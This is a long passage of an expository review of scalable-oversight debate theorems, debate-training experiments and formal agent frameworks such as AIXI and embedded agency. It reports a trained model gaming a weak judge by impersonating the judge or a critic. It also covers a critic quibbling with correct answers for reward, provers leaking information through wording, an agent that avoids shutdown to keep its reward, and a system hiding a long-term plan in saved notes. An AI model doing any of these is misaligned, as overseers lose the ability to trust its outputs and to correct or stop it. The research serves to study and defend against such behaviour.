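| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether 15 is prime. For numbers with n binary digits, the debate takes about n rounds. But Bob has to know which count is false, and the best counting method Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps. For 200-digit binary numbers, this is about 10³⁰ steps, far too many for a real AI system. Irving and colleagues described their complexity results only as analogies.

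### Honest provers with limited time

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest prover to run in polynomial time and still win against an opponent with unlimited time. It also limits the judge to much less work than the provers do. The provers and the judge can all consult an oracle, a black box that stands for human judgement on questions such as whether a sentence in a contract is clear. In practice the provers would predict people's answers, so only the judge's queries take up human time.

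Suppose it takes T steps to check a contract, and many of them need human judgement. Alice writes down the result of every step, Bob names one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. Bob can find an error by going through the steps himself, unless Alice is honest and there is none to find. Alice and Bob each need on the order of T log T steps to play honestly, but the number of human judgements stays constant as T grows.

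However, Alice must write out the whole argument, so the method works only when the argument has polynomial length and a sufficiently patient person could check all of it. The method also needs more human judgements when people's answers vary. Suppose that shifting the probabilities of those answers by one percentage point can shift the probability of the final result by up to K points. The judge then needs on the order of K² human judgements. For an argument with a million steps, once K reaches about 1,000, the judge needs about as many judgements as there are steps.

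Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured how much of a debate the judge has to read, again with unlimited provers. For a circuit with a million gates, Alice writes down the value of every gate and Bob names one gate. The judge reads the 20 binary digits of Bob's answer and three of Alice's values, 23 digits in all. The same method works on the judge's own computation, since Alice can write that out too, so for any problem in PSPACE the judge needs to read only on the order of log n digits.

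### Lies that neither side can find

If Alice doesn't write out the whole argument, she can tell a lie that Bob can't locate. Suppose N is the product of two very large primes and Alice claims that N is prime. Both players can use a fast test to see that this is false. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor of N. One of these ten claims is false, but Bob would have to factor N to find out which. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in experiments. It contradicts the original proposal's central claim, because refuting this lie is much harder than telling it.

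*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed each player's task. Bob now only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice must pick an estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

In the example, Bob gives each range a 90% chance of containing no divisor. Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either, so she will probably pick a range without one, where Bob's estimate is off by 10 percentage points. If she splits that range into ten, his next error is about one point. Her reward is proportional to his error, so the trick earns her very little.

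The general theorem is that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy whose estimates she can't distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. Bob needs a bounded multiple of Alice's computation, but the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. For ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, so the protocol suits arguments that split into only a few subclaims at each step.

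The protocol must also let an honest Alice win, which requires her argument to be stable. A step is ρ-stable if, for every ε, its conclusion has at most a ρ·ε probability of being wrong when each answer to a subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. If a conclusion requires all of 99 subclaims to be true, ρ is 99, because a 1% chance of error in each could add up to 99%. If it requires only a majority, and two-thirds are true, ρ is about 4.

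Without stability, Bob could defeat a true argument by expressing slight doubt about every part of it. The protocol therefore rejects some true conclusions, but it doesn't reward false ones. It can reject a conclusion that rests on a mathematical proof, for example, because one wrong step can invalidate the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that provers could support mathematical subclaims with computer-checked proofs instead.

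*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) improved on this protocol. In the new version, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend only on the structure of the argument and her answers. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 studies support it, so at least 17 of her 66 answers are lies, and a random pick finds one about a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 studies support it, a single lie could be enough, and Bob's chance of finding it falls to 1 in 50. The sensitivity limit rules out arguments like the second one.

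If the argument has five levels and ρ is 4 at each, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/4⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. A few thousand debates will therefore almost certainly catch it, whereas the full argument has 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, subclaims at the bottom. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and Bob's honest strategy no longer depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can use far fewer than ρᵈ queries for an argument with d levels.

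### Why later papers can use earlier ones

All these theorems are about strategies. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest prover has to win against every possible opponent, including one that is trying to deceive the judge, one that has made a mistake and one that has no goals. The theorem about prover-estimator debate lets Alice's strategies come from any set of functions, so we can apply it to Turing machines and to trained networks without first settling the disputes over what goals networks have.

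The polynomial limits also make the choice of machine unimportant. Moving from a random-access machine to a Turing machine may square the number of steps in an argument, but doubly-efficient debate still needs only a constant number of human judgements.

Precise definitions also made it possible to find and correct a mistake. The first version of the prover-estimator paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Three researchers who are now among its authors fixed the definition, and the July 2026 revision includes their correction. The new definition matches fractional block sensitivity, a quantity complexity theorists had already studied, so Li and colleagues could use existing mathematics for both their protocol and their lower bound.

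Researchers can also compare debate with methods that use only one prover. A theorem from around 1990 shows that a single prover can convince a randomised polynomial-time judge of any true answer to a problem in PSPACE. Its proof fails when the computation consults a black box such as human judgement, but the proof for debate still works. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) objected that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They built single-prover protocols for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong.

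Li and colleagues related this assumption to their own by showing that if a step's conclusion survives errors in any 10% of the answers, its fractional block sensitivity is at most about 10. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that a debate with an efficient honest opponent can be turned into a one-prover protocol with the same guarantees. A limit on how well one prover can keep its evidence private therefore applies to debate too.

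### Whether training finds the honest strategy

A theorem about optimal play doesn't guarantee that trained provers will play optimally. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies provers that have to learn from the judge's verdicts. In some of its examples, provers never learn the right answers if they compete, but learn them after a constant number of mistakes if they cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also proves, under its own assumptions about the provers' and judge's abilities, that cooperation works better than competition when the judge is weak.

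The best evidence that competitive training can work comes from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge:

| What determined the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, after reading the solution | 72.6% |
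| The judge, after reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first method and training on correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak later in training with a critic, but fell without one as the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions from the model without a critic included text impersonating the judge or a critic. The results of matches between earlier and later versions of the two players became fairly stable after about 40% of training, which is consistent with an equilibrium but doesn't show that the equilibrium is honest.

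The critic's behaviour suggests it wasn't entirely honest. In early tests it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, it learned to quibble with them because it received more reward for winning.

### Whether judges fit the model

In most of the theorems, the judge applies a fixed rule without error. Lechner and colleagues showed that for any constant d above 1, there is a problem that cooperating provers can learn with d mistakes if the judge is always right, but on which they make on the order of d·k mistakes if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. With d = 10, a hundred wrong verdicts could cause about a thousand mistakes, ignoring constants. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, the number of mistakes grows only about as fast as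 the number of wrong labels.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, with the weaker model of each pair as the judge. It compared debate with a procedure where the judge hears only one model defending its own answer. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 for three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims.

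Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In the theory, extra rounds let debate settle harder questions, so these tests may not have used much of debate's power. Kenton and colleagues did find that an extra round helped when they weakened the judge.

Human judges have also improved after debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 judgements from people across five experiments. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, before and after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single advocate brought no improvement. However, guessing would give 50%, and Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy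 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

None of these experiments used the recursive protocols from the theorems. They test whether hearing an opponent helps a judge, not whether the guarantees hold in practice.

### Outside the debate

The theorems are about the answers provers defend, but a transcript can also contain other information. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a prover can follow the rules honestly and still use its statements to disclose information it shouldn't. A correct answer can usually be worded in many ways, and the prover's choice of wording doesn't affect the judge's verdict.

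The original proposal runs debates only during training, and users then receive the first answer without a debate. In the 2023 version, a second model still looks for flaws after training, but no human judges the result. For a system that acts in the world, Irving and colleagues suggested a separate training debate about each action, but this would cover only the actions that someone submits for debate. To extend the guarantee to everything else the system does, developers would need evidence that it behaves the same way when no opponent is checking, and they would again have to study the network itself to get it.

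## Attempts to connect the agent frameworks

The debate theorems work without a model of an agent, but they cover only the answers that someone submits to a judge. A theorem about everything else a system does needs such a model, and people who prefer a different model will want to know whether the theorem still holds. For computers, simulations answer this question. A simulation theorem for agents would need three parts:

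- a map that takes each agent in one framework, and each situation it can face, to an agent and a situation in the other
- a named property that the map preserves, such as earning close to the highest possible reward or stopping when someone asks
- a limit on the loss, for example that if an agent ignores 1% of shutdown requests, its counterpart ignores at most 5%

A map between agent frameworks usually has to preserve more than one property. For example, a map could preserve acceptance of shutdown by sending every agent to a program that stops on request and otherwise does nothing, but we would learn nothing about useful agents from it. The map also has to preserve what the agent achieves. Decision problems are simpler because the map only has to preserve a yes-or-no answer.

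A translation that looks harmless can reverse an agent's attitude to shutdown. Suppose an agent maximises its total reward and receives nothing after shutdown. If it expects 0.3 points in each of ten remaining cycles, continuing is worth 3 and shutdown is worth 0, so it avoids shutdown. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change the order of any two policies that run for all ten cycles. But continuing is now worth −7 and shutdown is still worth 0, so the agent seeks shutdown.

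Losses also build up along a chain of translations. If each translation can multiply the share of ignored requests by five, a 1% limit becomes 5%, then 25%, then 125%, which guarantees nothing. Polynomial time is a coarse enough property to survive any fixed number of simulations. A comparable property for agents might be that the share of ignored requests falls below every fixed power of 1/k as the agent's computing budget k grows. This property still holds if the share is multiplied by five or by any fixed power of k. Cryptographers use the same standard for an attacker's chance of breaking a code.

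### A precedent from learning theory

Learning theorists faced a similar problem in the 1980s. In Leslie Valiant's 1984 model, a learner sees random examples labelled by a hidden rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must find a rule that mislabels at most a fraction ε of new examples. A class of rules is learnable if some algorithm can do this in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the length n of the examples and the size s of the hidden rule.

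Researchers soon had many variants of this model. They differed in whether the learner received a fixed sample or asked for examples one at a time, whether it was given s in advance, whether it could toss coins, and whether it had to halt on every run. *Equivalence of Models for Polynomial Learnability* (Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, 1988) gave conditions under which the variants make the same classes learnable, so that researchers could compare most of the existing theorems.

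The proofs are simulations. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) uses one to replace a learner that is given the rule's size s and the allowed failure probability δ with one that isn't. Suppose that, for some fixed ε and n, the original learner needs at most 100y² examples when the rule has size y and the allowed failure probability is 1/y. The new learner counts its examples, m, picks a y for which 100y² is at most m but 100(2y)² is more than m, and runs the original learner with that y. With 10,000 examples, y can be 10. For a rule of size 20 and a failure probability of 5%, the original learner needs at most 40,000 examples, and the new learner will pick a y of at least 20 if it has 160,000. This is four times as many examples, but the number needed is still polynomial.

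The equivalence has one exception. A learner that asks for examples and doesn't know the size s can guess it, test the rule it finds, and double the guess if the rule fails. Repeated unlucky tests can prolong this for any length of time, so the theorem allows such a learner to run forever with probability zero or close to it.

Checking a variant of a definition can matter long after researchers first use it. In 1990 Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved that for many classes, learnability implies an efficient way to find a compact rule that fits the data. Other researchers built on this theorem, although it assumed a learner that was given s and δ, a variant that Haussler and colleagues had not included in their comparison. Keinath-Esmail later showed that the theorem also holds for the standard definitions.

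Learning theorists sometimes had to change a definition to make it independent of how a rule is written. For example, if a learner must give its answer in the form "(a and b) or (c and d)", finding a rule that fits the examples is NP-complete. But the same rule can be written as "(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)", and rules of the second form are easy to learn. In *Towards Representation Independence in PAC Learning*, Warmuth describes how such cases led theorists to drop all requirements on the form of the answer and ask only for good predictions. He compares this with complexity theory, where people always look for definitions that don't depend on how a problem is written. The new definition came with its own reductions and complete problems.

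The equivalence fails when an adversary chooses the examples. In the mistake-bound model, the adversary can present examples in any order, and the learner may make only polynomially many mistakes. For a learner with unlimited computing power, this is no harder than learning from random examples, because it can predict by majority vote among all the rules that still fit. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of those rules, so a learner that starts with a million rules makes at most 19 mistakes.

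In *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain*, Avrim Blum proved that if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, some problems can be learned in polynomial time in the distribution-free model but not in the mistake-bound model. He built a long sequence of strings in which anyone who has seen one string can compute all the later ones and their labels, but none of the earlier ones. After seeing 99 random strings, a learner can label everything after the earliest of them, which is about 99% of the sequence on average. If an adversary presents the sequence backwards, the learner errs nearly half the time.

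These learners all label examples, and theorists agree on what counts as a mistake. AIXI, a logical inductor and a trained network have no shared task like this. Blum's result is still a useful warning for agents, because an agent's actions determine which examples it sees.

### What AIXI assumes about its world

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses two characters to explain how AIXI differs from a real agent. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy is a robot in the real world, and she is part of what she is trying to influence. AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei, which Demski and Garrabrant call dualistic.

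| AIXI | An agent inside its world | What no longer works |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed channels carry actions out and observations in | The world can affect the agent in any way, and may contain copies of it | Treating reward as a function of the action and picking the best input |
| The agent can consider every possible environment in full | The agent is smaller than its environment | Guarantees that require the true world to be among the agent's hypotheses |
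| The agent never has to think about itself | The agent can study and improve itself | Assuming that its goals and reasoning stay the same |
| The agent consists of something other than its environment | The agent and its environment consist of the same parts | Treating the agent as one unit with one goal |

The last row includes a danger that AIXI can't represent. An agent with a large goal may set up a smaller program to earn money for it. That program may then propose plans that raise money but wreck the larger goal. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent can create such a program by accident whenever it searches a space of programs rich enough to contain other agents.

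The third row concerns trust. An agent that builds a more intelligent successor decides what to build, but the successor will be better at achieving its own goals. The agent needs some assurance that the successor will respect the agent's goals, even if the agent described them badly. AIXI has no successors, so no theorem about AIXI can supply that assurance.

Making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do doesn't help much. Suppose a robot always turns left, and believes that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then expects turning right to go badly, because a damaged robot does everything badly. So it keeps turning left for a reason unrelated to what is on the right.

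These assumptions limit any map from AIXI to an embedded agent. For example, shutdown can affect AIXI only as an observation or as the end of its rewards, while someone can shut down an embedded agent such as Emmy by removing a part of her.

### Treating actions as part of the sequence

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to let it predict its own actions as well as its observations. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this fails. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies this agent, called joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and uses a mixture of environments, while joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's universal distribution to the whole alternating sequence of actions and observations, as if one program had produced both.

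Joint AIXI therefore treats its own actions as evidence about which world it is in. Suppose it considers two worlds equally likely, one whose program makes it say "yes" 90% of the time and one whose program makes it do so 10% of the time. When it says "yes", the probability it assigns to the first world rises from 50% to 90%, before the environment has responded.

Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI in a very simple environment that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. They proved that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on the prediction that the reward will equal the action, and the probability it gives to the whole series of rewards falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI does not have this problem. If this environment starts with a weight of 1/1,000 in its mixture, the probability it gives to the rewards never drops below 1/1,000, whatever the actions are.

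The universal distribution's probabilities for the next digit can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. Wyeth and Hutter showed that dividing by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1, fixes joint AIXI's failure. The corrected agent learns every deterministic environment that goes on forever, however an adversary picks the actions. Since rescaling is enough, joint AIXI must have given a substantial probability to there being no next digit at the bad steps, rather than confusing 0 with 1.

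The known failure of joint AIXI is narrower than people had assumed. Without the correction, joint AIXI fails on some sequences of actions that no program can generate. With the correction, nobody knows whether it learns environments that involve chance, though Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely. They assumed that an adversary picks the actions because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its own actions don't come from any program in its mixture. Nobody knows how joint AIXI behaves when it picks the actions itself, since it may never produce the sequences that cause the failure.

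### Agents that can model each other

The same mismatch appears when two AIXI agents interact. Each considers only computable environments, but an environment that contains the other agent isn't computable, so neither can assign any probability to its true environment.

Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't solve this. Suppose two players each have a list of strategies the other might use. The first player computes the best response to its list, which may not be on the second player's list. If we add it to the second player's list, that player's best response changes and may now be missing from the first player's list. This can go on forever. A player whose list includes the other's actual strategy has a "grain of truth", and the grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of hypotheses that contains the best responses to itself.

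Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano made this possible in 2015 with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does machine M output 1 on input x with a probability above p?", where M may itself query the oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. For example, a machine can query whether it will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then output 1 only if the answer is no. The oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, so the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time, and at exactly 1/2 the definition allows either answer.

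With such an oracle, the mixture over all machines that use the oracle is equivalent to one of those machines. An AIXI agent built on this mixture is therefore one of its own hypotheses, and so is any other agent of the same kind. Two main results carry over from ordinary AIXI:

- Predictions along the path the agent actually takes become accurate, including predictions about other agents.
- The total prediction error has a limit that depends only on the weight the agent first gave to the truth.

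In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players with a grain of truth who repeat a game eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Reflective oracles provide the grain of truth that this theorem assumes.

Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI excellent and perhaps underappreciated, partly because some reflective oracles are limit computable. This means a program can keep revising its answers until each one eventually stops changing. Ordinary AIXI may be harder to compute than that. Their main reservation is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would handle improving itself.

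Every agent must also use the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues call the result "precomputed consistency", because the oracle works out a set of mutually consistent answers before the agents meet. Two companies that built their systems separately would not share such an oracle.

### Putting the agent inside the universe

Reflective AIXI can model other agents, but it still treats itself as separate from its environment. Meulemans and colleagues dropped this separation in November 2025. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a whole universe, represented by a single program that produces both the agent's actions and its observations.

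They construct this agent with reflective oracles and also with a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the agent's own predictions. Each has costs:

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What it answers | Whether a given machine outputs 1 with a probability above p | Whether the shared mixture gives the next digit a probability above p |
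| Programs that never answer | The oracle divides their probability between 0 and 1 arbitrarily | They add nothing to the prediction |
| Priors | Agents can have different ones | All agents have the same one |
| Planning | Unlimited | A finite number of steps, which can increase over time |

Both versions solve the grain-of-truth problem, so the convergence of predictions carries over to agents that are part of their universe. But a dualistic agent and an embedded agent can act completely differently. Suppose two copies of an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. A dualistic agent treats the other player's move as independent of its own, so it defects, which earns more whatever the other player does. An embedded agent treats its own move as evidence about the copy's.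 If it gives probability p to the copy making the same move, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

So a map between the two frameworks can send optimal agents to optimal agents, or send agents that defect against their copies to agents that also defect against theirs, but in this case it can't do both.

One of the new theorems holds for every universal machine, which is rare in this field. Under a Solomonoff prior over universes, the agent and its environment are always related, and in some universes they are related to any degree we like. This is because repetition adds little to the length of a description. If an agent's program has 1,000 binary digits, describing a universe with two copies of it takes little more than 1,000 digits, while describing a universe with two unrelated agents of that length takes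 about 2,000. The first universe therefore gets roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much weight. The choice of machine affects how strong the relation is, but can't remove it.

AIXI's trouble with bad priors also carries over to embedded agents, and is worse for them. An embedded agent can treat departing from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. It then never departs, and never finds out whether the low rewards were real. Meulemans and colleagues used this kind of prior to show that, for a suitably chosen universal machine and environment, an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead may never learn to respond well, even as judged by its own beliefs. The result also covers Self-AIXI and refutes a conjecture that Self-AIXI's designers had made about all reasonable sets of hypotheses.

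If the agents plan further ahead as time passes and their calculation errors shrink, they converge, but only to a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent acts almost optimally given its beliefs and sees nothing that contradicts them. Its beliefs about the results of actions that nobody takes may still be wrong.

This work handles self-prediction best of the four differences between Alexei and Emmy. The agent is still not smaller than its world, since it considers every universe that such machines can produce. Meulemans and colleagues also leave open how an agent could safely change its own goals or decision procedure.

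All these results connect AIXI with its own variants, and none of them turns a logical inductor into AIXI or the reverse. The closest link to trained networks is an analogy. Meulemans and colleagues regard their agent as an idealised model of language models because both predict actions and observations in a single sequence. But they expect any practical approximation to lose the grain of truth, and they don't know whether performance would then decline slightly or collapse. A transfer theorem would have to quantify that loss.

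### Does every verdict depend on a frame?

A more basic objection is that there may be no fact about agents for a theorem to preserve. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can judge whether a system is an agent only after making four choices, which together form a reference frame:

- **Where the system ends.** A person's stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. For a learning program, we could draw the line around the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and quantities such as the optimal policy can change with the line.
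- **Where its actions come from.** A bird flaps its wings, but a wrecking ball knocks over a wall. One method answers this question with a diagram of causes and effects, and it can find an agent with one choice of variables and none with another.
- **What counts as a goal.** We can describe a broken thermostat that is stuck at 20 degrees as aiming for 20 degrees. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour at all.
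- **What counts as adapting.** A fixed rule that turns the heating on below 20 degrees responds to the temperature. But it never changes the rule, so in another sense it doesn't adapt.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical. They give no formal definition of a frame and no proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

The argument is convincing as far as it goes, but dependence on a frame does not rule out a transfer theorem. Velocity also depends on the reference frame, and a formula converts it from one frame to another. Running time depends on the machine and the cost model, yet P is the same for all the usual ones. Abel and colleagues show that many systems count as agents under one frame and not under another. However, they include frames that few people would use, such as one where a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. To show that no useful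 invariant exists, they would need to find such conflicts among frames that all meet some reasonable standard, and nobody has yet stated that standard.

The four choices also differ in how hard they make it to translate results between frameworks. If two researchers draw the boundary of a chatbot differently, they can often translate between their results by listing what each boundary includes. They can't do this when they differ about its goals, because two reward functions that fit all the behaviour so far can imply opposite actions in future.

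### Fixing a frame by convention

Complexity theorists settled some of their choices by convention, including logarithmic cost and the word length of the word RAM. Alignment researchers could likewise agree that, for a language model, the agent is one set of weights in one conversation, its goal is the instruction it receives, and adapting means any change in its output after new information. Experiments that follow this convention would at least be about the same thing.

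Complexity theorists had reasons for their conventions, though. They could tell that it was a mistake to count multiplication as one step regardless of the numbers' length, because writing down a long number takes time on any physical machine.

It is harder to see what would expose a bad convention for agents. Suppose a system saves notes at the end of each conversation and reads them at the start of the next. If researchers define the agent as a single conversation, a test could find that it never pursues anything for longer than an hour. If they include the notes, the same system may be carrying out a plan that lasts for months. Researchers who all used the first definition could compare their results, but none of their tests would detect the plan.

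Abel and colleagues suggest one possible standard, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so helps us predict it. We could prefer the frame that gives the best predictions. In this example, that would favour including the notes, because they help us predict what the system does in later conversations. But the best frame depends on which predictions we care about. An engineer forecasting the length of the next reply would gain little from including the notes.

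A cautious alternative for safety is to accept a guarantee only if it holds in every frame on an agreed list. For example, a claim that a system accepts shutdown would have to hold for one conversation, for the weights together with the notes, and for a group of copies that share work. This is weaker than a transfer theorem because each frame needs a separate check, but nobody has to prove that the frames agree.

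### What researchers should do next

Cole Wyeth favours making universal AI the central paradigm. AIXI already has precise definitions and a body of theorems, and he and Hutter argue that the most direct way of embedding it has been "seriously neglected". Their results support this by showing that a failure people had assumed can be partly repaired. If everyone worked on variants of AIXI, each new variant would need only one connection to the rest. But this framework deals least with the limits on computing power that every real system has, and many of its results depend on the choice of universal machine.

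Another approach is to start from real systems and look for structure that they must share. John Wentworth has proposed looking for selection theorems, which would show what kinds of agents training, evolution or markets tend to produce. Richens and colleagues proved a theorem of a similar kind, that competent agents contain a world model. Its premise concerns only what an agent can do, so it applies to any framework in which we can state the premise, without a map between frameworks. So far, we have learned more from such theorems about what an agent knows than about what it wants.

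Meulemans and colleagues develop two kinds of oracle side by side, list what each can't do, and leave combining them to later work. The history of learning theory favours keeping several frameworks in this way. Researchers used many variant models of learning for several years before Haussler and colleagues proved most of them equivalent, and they learned from the variety which details mattered. This worked because the models were similar enough to simulate one another. If agent frameworks are not that similar, theorists could spend a long time proving results that never combine.

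Many researchers work empirically without waiting for a framework. Kenton and colleagues trained a model with a critic and measured whether it still learned to fool the judge, without having to decide what the model's goal was. Everitt and colleagues measured goal-directedness using their own definition, and other researchers can repeat the test even if they reject that definition. Such work can quickly show that a method helps with current models, but researchers have to rerun the experiments when the models change, because no theorem establishes which results will still hold.

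These approaches can support each other. Experiments can show which assumptions trained systems come close to meeting, and theorists can then look for maps between the frameworks that make those assumptions. A useful first target could cover two frameworks, a single property such as acceptance of shutdown, and a class of environments simple enough for both frameworks to describe. That would be much narrower than an invariance thesis for all agents.
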